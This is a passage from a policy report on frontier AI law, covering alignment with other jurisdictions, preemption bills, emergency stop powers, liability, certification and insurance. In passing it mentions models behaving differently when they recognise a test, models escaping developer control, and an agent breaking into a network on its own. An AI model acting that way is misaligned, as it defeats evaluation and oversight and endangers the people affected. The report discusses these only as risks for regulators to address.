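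## Aligning the bill with other jurisdictions' rules

A developer that sells one model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois will soon have to follow four sets of rules about many of the same risks, and a British law would add a fifth. Some of the extra work makes the model safer, but much of it only repeats checks and paperwork. Drafters can reduce this repetition by aligning their bill with other laws in five main ways.

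| Method | Cost it removes | Cost it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy another law's text | Learning new definitions and duties | Separate filings and regulators; texts that drift apart as legislatures amend them |
| Cite a common technical standard | Running different tests for each country | Separate enforcement, and a wait until the standard exists |
| Accept compliance with another law | Writing a second report or framework | Checking that the other law stays strict enough |
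| Mutual recognition of tests | Repeated tests and the delay they cause | Years of preparation by regulators; a separate decision in each country |
| Preemption | Duplicate state duties within one country | Foreign rules, lawsuits over scope, the loss of stronger state duties |

### Copying, citing and accepting

New York copied much of California's text, so a company can write one framework for both states. But the deadline for reporting most incidents is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, so a developer needs two procedures or has to meet the shorter deadline in both states.

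A technical standard can go into more detail than a statute, for example on how to protect model weights. The FRONTIER Act would require frameworks to incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry practices, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, had earlier called in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* for American-led technical standards and cooperation with like-minded countries. If Britain and the United States cited the same standard, a developer could prepare one set of records for both. A bill should cite a dated version of the standard, because citing "the current version" would let a private committee change the law by revising the standard.

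California already lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting law instead of the state's rules if the Office of Emergency Services designates that law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rules are no longer at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress has not yet enacted a frontier reporting law that the office could designate. The clause covers only incidents, so a developer would still have to publish a framework under California law even if a federal law required a nearly identical one.

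A British bill could apply the same idea to frameworks: "A framework that meets the EU Code of Practice satisfies this section if the developer sends the regulator an unredacted copy." Britain could do this without negotiating with anyone, but British companies would get nothing in return, and Britain would have to watch for changes to a code it doesn't control.

### Mutual recognition in medicines and aviation

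Mutual recognition takes more preparation, because each regulator gives up some of its own checks. The United States and the EU recognize each other's inspections of medicine factories. Their agreement covers whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, such as keeping equipment clean and recording each batch. Each side still decides for itself whether a medicine works and may go on sale.

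The process has five steps:

1. The two sides choose a narrow subject and leave out products on which they aren't ready to trust each other. The Americans and Europeans at first left out human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.
2. Each regulator studies the other's laws, inspector training, conflict-of-interest rules and past reports. From 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also sent staff to observe audits of European inspectorates.
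3. Each regulator makes a formal finding that the other is capable. The FDA did this one country at a time. It recognized eight European authorities in November 2017 and those of all 28 EU members by July 2019.
4. The regulators exchange inspection reports and rely on them instead of visiting the same factory twice. They also warn each other about dangerous defects.
5. They keep checking. If an authority's work deteriorates, the other side can suspend recognition and resume its own inspections.

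Neither side gives up its emergency authority. The FDA can still inspect a European factory if it has a reason to, or block a shipment that may be dangerous. The two sides were slow to build trust. They signed their first agreement in 1998 but never fully put its section on medicines into practice, and had to renegotiate that section.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why each country should keep its emergency authority. The EU's aviation regulator had relied heavily on the American certification, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. After a second crash in March 2019, China, Britain and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The American regulator let it fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator waited until January 2021, after completing its own review.

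The savings could be considerable for AI. If five countries each tested the same 20 models a year at £2 million per evaluation, they would spend £200 million a year in total. If one country tested each model and the other four each repeated a tenth of the tests, the total would fall to £56 million. Developers would also spend less time helping testers before a release.

But fewer tests mean fewer chances to notice a danger. If one test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time, two independent tests both miss it only 9% of the time. The real benefit of a second test is probably smaller, since testers tend to use similar methods and make the same mistakes. Even so, it would be sensible for a second country to test the most capable models in full.

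### What AI testing still lacks

AI testers have no agreed standard for dangerous abilities, whereas a factory inspector can compare a company's practices with a written standard. Under the American state laws, developers choose their own thresholds, so two competent testers could agree on a model's score and disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release. The score also depends on how much time, computing power and expertise the testers use. One team might get a model to write a working cyberattack after a week, while another gives up after a day and reports that the model can't. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and its developer can modify it the day after the test ends.

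The testing bodies are not ready either. Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on voluntary cooperation. The US body, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that, under a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing before release, developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Foreign regulators would then have no completed CAISI test to rely on.

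Britain and the United States have some experience to build on, since their institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. They could start by recognizing each other's security inspections. Checking whether a company encrypts its weights and limits who can copy them is much more like inspecting a factory than estimating whether a model could help make a virus is. When the institutes test for dangerous abilities, they should exchange full records, and each country should draw its own conclusions until repeated joint tests show that the institutes usually agree.

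A British bill could include the power to rely on foreign tests now and leave ministers to use it later: "The regulator may rely on a foreign authority's test if it has assessed that authority within two years and has the full results. This does not limit its power to repeat the test or act in an emergency."

### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Congress can preempt state law whether or not the states agree, so preemption doesn't require regulators to trust each other. A federal minimum, or floor, sets duties that apply in every state and lets states add to them, while a federal maximum, or ceiling, forbids states to require more. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply under a minimum but not under a maximum.

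A federal bill should state whether it overrides state laws on the same subject. If it doesn't, courts have to decide whether a state law conflicts with the federal one, or whether Congress meant to take over the whole subject. California's SB 53 explicitly overrides any rule the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

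Federal attempts to stop state AI laws began before Congress had a replacement for them. In 2025, Congress discussed and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, according to CSIS, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

### The Great American AI Act draft

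The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026 would impose federal duties in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and general laws on matters such as product liability, civil rights and consumer privacy would remain.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but "preempt" a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself makes no such distinction, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace all three frontier laws. State attorneys general would keep a role, since they could enforce the federal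 duties and request developers' confidential reports.

No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so it is uncertain how many other laws would be preempted. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the phrase narrower than "relating to," which would cover almost any law that mentioned AI. But he expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which the state had no power to do. A state law on children's chatbots could fail for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

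Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He worries even more that it would block laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models may be much more dangerous. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept federal duties displacing state duties if each displaced only those on the same subject.

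This exchange seems fair, and it would avoid turning child-safety groups against a frontier bill that doesn't address their concerns. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to preemption more generally, telling Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake" because states have often acted on technology when Congress did not.

The three-year limit partly addresses this objection. Trahan's office argues that it would force Congress to stay involved, and if Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers. But three years is a long time in AI, and developers would have to prepare for state laws to return suddenly when the limit expires.

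### The FRONTIER Act and the November plan

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause when they turned the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the new clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It would leave in place state laws protecting minors, rules for companies that deploy AI, and states' own purchasing rules.

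Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to displacing state safeguards and says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new federal rules.

A drafter could fix two problems with the clause. First, the sponsors' summary describes a ban on "new substantive obligations," which might seem to spare laws already in force, but it also names the three enacted state laws as targets. The bill should list the sections of state law it displaces. Second, as explained earlier, the federal duty to hire a verifier might never take effect. If the ban on state verification laws applied in the meantime, developers would have no verification duty. Adding one sentence would prevent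 this: "This Act displaces a state duty only while a federal duty on the same subject is in force."

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. Two months later, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a House bill to set such a minimum, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

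| Proposal | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Maximum on AI development for three years | Discussion draft of June 4, 2026; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Maximum on transparency, audits, verification and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee, with no later action recorded by early September |
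| SAFE AI Act | Minimum | Outline released November 19, 2026; sponsors still writing the text |

A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, which leaves little time to pass any of these proposals. Bills that have not passed by then would have to start again in the next Congress.

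### What a patchwork of state laws costs

Supporters of preemption argue that complying with many different state laws would waste developers' time. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state" patchwork. State laws could also contradict each other if, for example, one required a developer to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret.

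Nobody seems to have measured the cost of complying with different jurisdictions' frontier AI laws. The closest estimate is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, projected that if all fifty states had different privacy laws, businesses would spend $98 billion to $112 billion a year complying with the laws of states other than their own. This estimate has little relevance here because privacy laws can apply to any business with customer records, while a frontier law covers perhaps eight developers.

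Suppose each additional near-copy of SB 53 costs a developer £0.3 million a year in legal advice and filings. For eight developers, the New York and Illinois laws together would add about £5 million, or 6% of the £80 million compliance cost estimated earlier. Near-copies in all 49 other states would add about £118 million. Duplicate audits could cost more. If every state required its own £0.5 million audit, the eight developers would pay £200 million a year in total, instead of £4 million for one audit each.

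Most of that cost comes from repeating the same audit, so Congress could reduce it without setting a federal maximum. It could set a minimum and add: "A state may impose further duties, but it must accept a federal filing or audit for any duty that the two laws share." States could still require extra tests, and developers would pay only for the extra work.

The existing laws are also quite similar. All three states mandate transparency, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers that mandate the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. CSIS goes further and calls the state laws a strategic asset, because Congress can see which ideas survived opposition before writing its own law.

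State laws are less useful for testing what prevents harm. Researchers usually study state laws by comparing places with different rules, but the same few developers operate under all three frontier laws. An audit that Illinois requires may improve a company's safety everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The audit could still show how much auditing costs and whether auditors can get the records they need. If Congress limits what states can require in 2027, that trial might end before the first Illinois audit in 2028.

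The federal government's greater capacity is a better argument for a national law than the cost of a patchwork of state laws. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a very basic framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards and employ specialists that a state would struggle to hire, though it could also do this under a federal law that sets a floor and lets states go further.

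### Whether one country's rules spread

A legislature's rules can spread abroad even though it cannot preempt another country's law. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect," describes two ways this happens. Companies may follow one market's rules everywhere because separate versions cost more, or other governments may copy the law. Apple did the first when it switched its iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, before the EU's requirement for new phones took effect in December 2024.

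Some duties in a frontier bill would spread in the same way. A company that improves the security of its model's weights to satisfy one government protects that model for everyone. Launch dates and features are much easier to vary by country. When Meta released Llama 3.2, for example, its license barred developers based in the EU from using the versions that could process images.

Suppose a British law adds two weeks of testing for a developer with £30 billion in worldwide sales, including £600 million in Britain, and a new model raises sales by 10%. Waiting two weeks everywhere would cost about £115 million in sales, while waiting only in Britain would cost £2.3 million. The developer would almost certainly delay only the British release. A market-driven "London effect" is therefore plausible for security rules but unlikely for waiting periods, unless the tests find a fault that the developer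 fixes in every version.

Imitation is harder to trace, because the laws and the companies' own practices developed together. CSIS credits shared participants more than EU influence, and it identifies President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as the source of the compute threshold in most state bills. One of the shared participants, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, helped lead the EU code's working group on transparency and co-wrote California's report on frontier AI policy. State legislators coordinated their bills, and some civil society groups involved on both sides of the Atlantic had the same funders.

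This explanation fits the timing better than a simple Brussels effect. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, about two years before the EU finished its code, so European officials may have learned as much from companies as companies learned from them. But shared participants don't rule out imitation, and CSIS also describes a "lock-in effect" in which bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward California's text once it was final.

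Britain could probably have more influence through its expertise than through the size of its market. The AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024, and evaluators elsewhere can use it without waiting for a new law. Other countries might similarly adopt parts of a British statute if the government published evidence on what each duty cost and which dangers it helped to identify.

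### When jurisdictions compete to be lenient

Rules can also become weaker as they spread. CSIS found that the state bills lost their most controversial provisions as they became more alike. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban from the final text.

This doesn't prove that states were competing for AI companies, because lobbying by the same companies in each state could have produced the same result. Illinois also did the opposite by keeping its audit requirement. A law that applies based on where a developer sells its models gives the developer little reason to move its headquarters, though the developer may still threaten to withhold a model.

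Countries have an incentive to be lenient, however, because each pays for its own rules but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a British rule lowers the yearly probability of a £3 trillion global disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The rule is worth £3 billion a year to the world, but Britain, with about 3% of world output, receives only about £90 million. If the rule costs Britain £200 million a year in lost investment, Britain gains by dropping it, even though the world as a whole loses. An agreement on common minimum duties would help, because no participant could then attract investment by going below them.

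Mutual recognition makes the problem worse if developers can choose their own tester. In the EU, a medical device maker could get its product approved by a private certifier in any member state and then sell it across the EU. In 2012, undercover reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* asked several certifiers to approve a fictitious hip implant modeled on a recalled one, and some were willing. The EU tightened its rules in 2017.

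Governments that recognize each other's AI tests should approve testers individually and assign one to each model. If a model passes a test in one country and fails the same test in another, the regulators should investigate both the model and the tester that passed it. They should also suspend recognition of that tester's work on similar models until they know why the results differed.

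## Powers to stop a model and liability for harm

A regulator needs the power to stop a developer from releasing a model that has failed a safety test. Liability makes the developer pay after a model causes harm, though the prospect of paying may also lead it to be careful beforehand.

### The choices in a stop power

The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. Two months later, five Democratic senators questioned the administration's responses to new models, which *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) called haphazard. In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), they asked which laws the administration intended to use for such restrictions and which officials would decide. A statute should specify the legal authority and the responsible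 officials in advance.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed answers so far. The U.S. House of Representatives text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending risk of harm above a threshold like California's. But if a model can help a criminal make a virus and the laboratory work takes six months, a developer could argue that the danger isn't imminent yet. A better trigger would be a risk "likely to cause harm before any other power in this Act could prevent it."

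The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. This makes a politician answerable for a very costly decision, though it lets the politician ignore the specialists. The bill limits that danger by requiring written reasons for any final order and notice to Congress within three days.

The Secretary can issue orders without prior court approval. A provisional order requires a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself runs, and the Secretary has another 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a low standard. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

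Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, let the order expire, and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. A court can overturn a final order only if it finds the order arbitrary or unlawful. A bill should allow the developer to go to court within the first week or two.

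The power also covers models that a company uses only internally. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says this matters because the most capable models at any moment are those running inside the laboratories. But the bill contains no power to demand documents, so the department would struggle to find such a model or check that the company had stopped using it. Only the verifiers hired by the roughly five largest developers must report an imminent danger to the government, and they have 72 hours to do so. A drafter should extend that duty to every covered developer and let inspectors read the logs of any suspended model. A suspension order should still allow engineers to run the model in isolation, because they may need to run it to fix it.

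An order can be limited to particular users or functions, and the Secretary must lift it once the danger has passed. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future directive like the one in June would be unenforceable if it were based largely on such a risk. But a president could describe the reason as ordinary national security instead, so this restriction may protect developers less than it seems to.

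### Three other American proposals

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the same committee, published a separate framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) makes clear that she was not involved in negotiating the bill, although *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that she had "weighed in" on it.

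The negotiators would let a company challenge a blocking decision in federal court, which suggests the government would act first. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and Stan noted in mid-September that they had published no text. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign a new AI law.

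Cantwell's framework isn't a bill either. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, write safety standards for frontier models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties.

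The Anthropic draft, which Politico published on October 16, is much more specific. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it was circulating the text in Congress. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove that the model presented a foreseeable and imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The first suspension would last 45 days, but *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft as unfinished, with an empty findings section and several numbers still in brackets.

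| Choice | Senate negotiators | Cantwell's framework | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model the government considers unsafe; details undecided | No independent audit showing that the model meets federal standards | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing damage above $1 billion |
| Who decides | The government, subject to challenge in court | Auditors apply NIST's standards; enforcement undecided | One federal court in Washington |
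| Who must prove the case | Undecided | The developer has to pass the audit | The Commerce Department |
| Court approval first | Apparently not | Undecided | Yes |
| Length | Undecided | Until the model passes | 45 days at first |
| Internal use | Reported power covers releases | Audit comes before release; standards also cover escapes from testing | Covers use as well as release, which may include internal use |

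Cantwell's approach differs most from the others because it would keep an unaudited model off the market even if nobody had evidence against it, while an emergency power affects only models that have already caused concern. Requiring an audit first protects the public from dangers that officials haven't noticed, but it could delay every new model, and a shortage of auditors would lengthen the delay.

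The Anthropic draft puts the heaviest burden on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reports that the draft would also bar other federal agencies from doing so.

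*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft turned existing proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because a company that circulates a draft is usually asking for what is in it. Cimino also promised to rewrite the clause on state laws. Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

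The case for involving a judge early is still strong. A court would probably have asked for better evidence before approving the June order. Court approval can be quick, since American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The draft's weakness is its one-sided list of harms, which one added sentence could fix: "The court must also consider the harm that the model could cause if it remained available."

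British peers have also called for emergency powers over AI. The trigger in the MP Alex Sobel's clause is a security breach that has already happened. That is easy to prove, but it comes too late for a model that could help make a virus. A British power could halt a project at Google DeepMind's London offices, but for most American models it could only cut off British users.

### Stopping a safe model or missing a dangerous one

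A regulator can mistakenly stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one in use. A higher standard of proof for stopping a model makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. The best standard therefore depends on how harmful each mistake is.

Suppose a British regulator receives 100 warnings over several years, each about a different model that accounts for 7% of the country's AI use. On the high OECD estimate used earlier, stopping one of these models for 45 days costs about £0.33 billion. Suppose also that 12 of the models are dangerous, and that each of the 12 has a 10% chance of causing a £100 billion disaster if nobody stops it. Failing to stop one of them therefore costs £10 billion on average.

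The regulator can't tell which 12 they are, but it does know how strong the evidence is:

- In five cases the evidence is very strong, and four of these models are dangerous.
- In five cases it is fairly strong, and three are dangerous.
- In 40 cases it is weak, and four are dangerous.
- In 50 cases it is very weak, and one is dangerous.

The table shows what happens under three standards of proof. The last column repeats the calculation for a disaster of only £1 billion.

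| Standard for stopping a model | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Cost of mistakes, £100 billion disaster | Cost of mistakes, £1 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence (very strong cases only) | 1 | 8 | £80 billion | £1.1 billion |
| More likely than not (very and fairly strong cases) | 3 | 5 | £51 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Reasonable suspicion (all but the very weak cases) | 39 | 1 | £23 billion | £13 billion |

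For the larger disaster, reasonable suspicion is the best standard, even though 39 of the 50 orders are mistakes. For the smaller one, the regulator should demand clear evidence. The general rule is to stop a model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds:

Cost of a mistaken stop ÷ (cost of a mistaken stop + cost of a missed danger)

This gives 0.33 ÷ 10.33, or about 3%, for the larger disaster and 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or about 77%, for the smaller one. The American drafts set their minimum harm at $1 billion, which is close to the level at which a demanding standard makes sense, but their sponsors worry mainly about much larger disasters.

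A government that made 39 mistaken orders would lose the trust of developers, who might stop offering new models in Britain. Shortening the first order from 45 days to seven would solve much of this problem, and would cut the cost of each mistake to about £0.05 billion and the cost of all 39 from £13 billion to £2 billion. The regulator could use the week to run more tests, and a court could then apply a higher standard to any extension. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can similarly authorize emergency surveillance but must apply to a court within seven days.

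The bill should also separate the standard of proof from the size of the risk. The regulator should have to prove only that the risk exists, under a clause such as "A court may extend the order if it is more likely than not that the model creates at least a 1% chance of catastrophic harm within a year." If the regulator had to prove that a disaster was more likely than not to happen, a model with a 10% chance of killing a million people would stay on sale. Since testers can rarely measure such probabilities, the bill should list evidence that counts toward proving the risk, such as a test in which the model gave a novice a workable plan for making a virus.

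### Why an order can't recall downloaded weights

A developer can obey a stop order by switching off its servers, but that doesn't stop open-weight copies running on other people's computers. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey a request to delete it, 100 people still have copies and can make more. Theft of a closed model's weights creates the same problem.

The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of a model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. A website that keeps distributing the model on the developer's behalf might have to stop, but someone who has already downloaded the weights and runs them independently probably would not.

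Dean Ball wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change with later models.

If the risks do come to outweigh the benefits, a stop power will be useful mainly before release. A bill could require a covered developer to notify the regulator 30 days before publishing weights. The regulator could then object while the developer still held the only copies. The notice period can overlap with the developer's final tests, so it need not delay the release.

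An order issued after people have downloaded a model can still stop the developer from publishing an improved version. But criminals would learn from the announcement which model to look for, so the regulator should warn hospitals, power companies and other likely targets before making the order public.

### What a duty of care adds

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. The Senate negotiators want to create one for AI developers, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable."

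American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the size of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of a £100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents £100 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that refuses to adopt it is negligent under the test. The test is clear in principle, but a judge would have as much trouble estimating the probability as the verifiers discussed earlier would.

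A duty of care has the advantage of covering dangers the statute doesn't list. Its effect depends on who can enforce it. If only the government can, the duty works like a loosely worded regulation. If victims can also sue, developers have to consider lawsuits in any court in the country, and their insurers will want to know what they are doing.

### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions that determine whether direct regulation or the threat of lawsuits controls a risk better. For catastrophic AI harm, they mostly favor regulation.

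Liability works well when a company knows more about its risks than a regulator does, because the company can choose the cheapest precaution itself. Frontier developers know more about their own training methods and safeguards. But governments know more about terrorists and hostile states, and a regulator that receives incident reports from every company can see patterns that no single developer can. Developers' knowledge therefore favors liability for everyday failures, but only weakly for disasters.

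Developers' limited ability to pay is a much bigger problem. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Suppose the developer in the previous example has £20 billion in assets. The £50 million safeguard would prevent £100 million of expected harm to society but save the developer only £20 million in expected damages (0.1% of £20 billion). A developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. Liability can't deter harms that end civilization, because no court would be left to award damages.

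The developer may also escape a lawsuit. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, especially if it ran on a private computer. If they did find out, the developer could blame the attacker, or argue that a textbook contained the same information. If victims have a 25% chance of winning, the safeguard saves the developer only £5 million a year, a tenth of its cost.

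Shavell's remaining condition is administrative cost, which usually favors liability because courts act only after someone is hurt, while regulators must check everyone all the time. In a large industry this difference can decide which tool is better. But a frontier bill covers perhaps eight developers, and the yearly compliance audits estimated earlier would cost about £4 million in total, so relying on liability instead would save little.

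The same conditions favour lawsuits for ordinary harms. If a faulty AI agent deletes a company's customer records and causes £2 million in damage, the company knows whom to sue and the developer can afford to pay. Waiting for a regulator to write a rule about every such failure would be slow and expensive. A frontier bill should therefore leave ordinary lawsuits alone and use audits, testing and stop powers for the disasters that lawsuits handle badly.

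To make liability work for larger risks, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if the same behavior could have caused a catastrophe. A developer whose agent briefly cut off a hospital's power might then pay for the much worse outcome it risked. The court would act while the company still had money to pay and the victims were still alive. But a jury would have to put a price on a disaster that never happened, and some dangerous models may not cause a smaller accident first.

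### Ball's safe harbor for certified developers

Ball, who also co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate developers as companies, proposes that the government authorize and supervise several private certification bodies. A developer could choose to join one and meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse its models.

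If a criminal used a model to write ransomware and attacked a hospital with it, the hospital could normally sue the developer for failing to prevent the misuse. If the developer were certified, that claim would fail, but the hospital could still sue the criminal. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Certification shouldn't protect the developer if a model breaks into the hospital's network on its own, because no customer has misused it. Cases in between would be difficult, such as when a customer tells an agent to "get the data however you can."

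The certification bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball thinks this system would adapt to new technology faster than a central regulator could. The precautions he has in mind include monitoring use for illicit requests, making safeguards harder to bypass and giving models to the government for national security testing before release. A voluntary plan may also face less opposition than a mandatory one.

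Critics can object that the protection removes a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a new filter would cost £2 million a year and prevent £10 million of fraud, and victims could recover half of their losses from the developer. An uncertified developer would install the filter to avoid £5 million in claims. A certified developer would save nothing in claims, so it might not install the filter unless its certifier required it. Shavell made a similar point about regulation in general. If following the rules always protects a company from lawsuits, it has no reason to do more than the rules require.

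Ball answers that the certificate replaces one incentive with another, because the developer must show that it meets the higher standard before anyone is hurt, and would lose its protection if it lost the certificate. This argument is fairly convincing for catastrophic misuse. In the earlier example, lawsuits gave the developer only a £5 million incentive to buy a £50 million safeguard, so a certifier that required the safeguard would do much more good than the lawsuits it replaced.

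The answer is weaker for ordinary fraud, because lawsuits already work there. It also depends on certifiers being strict. Ball includes safeguards against developers choosing the most lenient certifier, but the government would have to be willing to shut down a popular one. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock expects the Anthropic draft's unlicensed evaluators to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits."

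A narrower safe harbor would keep most of the benefit: "A certified developer is presumed to have taken reasonable care against the kinds of misuse that its certificate covers. A claimant may rebut this by showing that the developer knew of a specific danger and failed to act." The developer would win most routine cases quickly but would still have a reason to fix problems its certifier missed. A developer that lied to its certifier or hid an incident should lose the presumption.

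### Compulsory insurance

Requiring developers to carry insurance would help victims when a developer can't pay. It could also improve safety, because an insurer can charge careful companies less and refuse to cover reckless ones. If a developer must carry £5 billion of cover and the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount is 0.1%, the premium is £5 million a year before the insurer adds its costs and a margin for uncertainty.

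That margin could be large. Insurers set prices by studying past losses, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. One flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of businesses on the same day, so an insurer can't count on premiums from customers who make no claims to cover the few who do. If the law requires too much coverage, insurers may refuse to offer it, and the requirement would then keep models off the market even if no regulator had judged them dangerous.

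The American system for insuring nuclear accidents offers a partial solution. Reactor owners each buy a private policy, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, they all contribute to a shared fund. Together these cover about $16 billion. If eight AI developers each promised to pay £2 billion after a disaster, they would provide a similar sum, and each would have a financial reason to complain about a careless rival. But £16 billion would pay for less than a sixth of a £100 billion disaster. A sensible bill would require developers to carry enough insurance for the accidents that insurers can price. It would also set in advance how much of the rest the government would cover and what it would charge developers for that cover.

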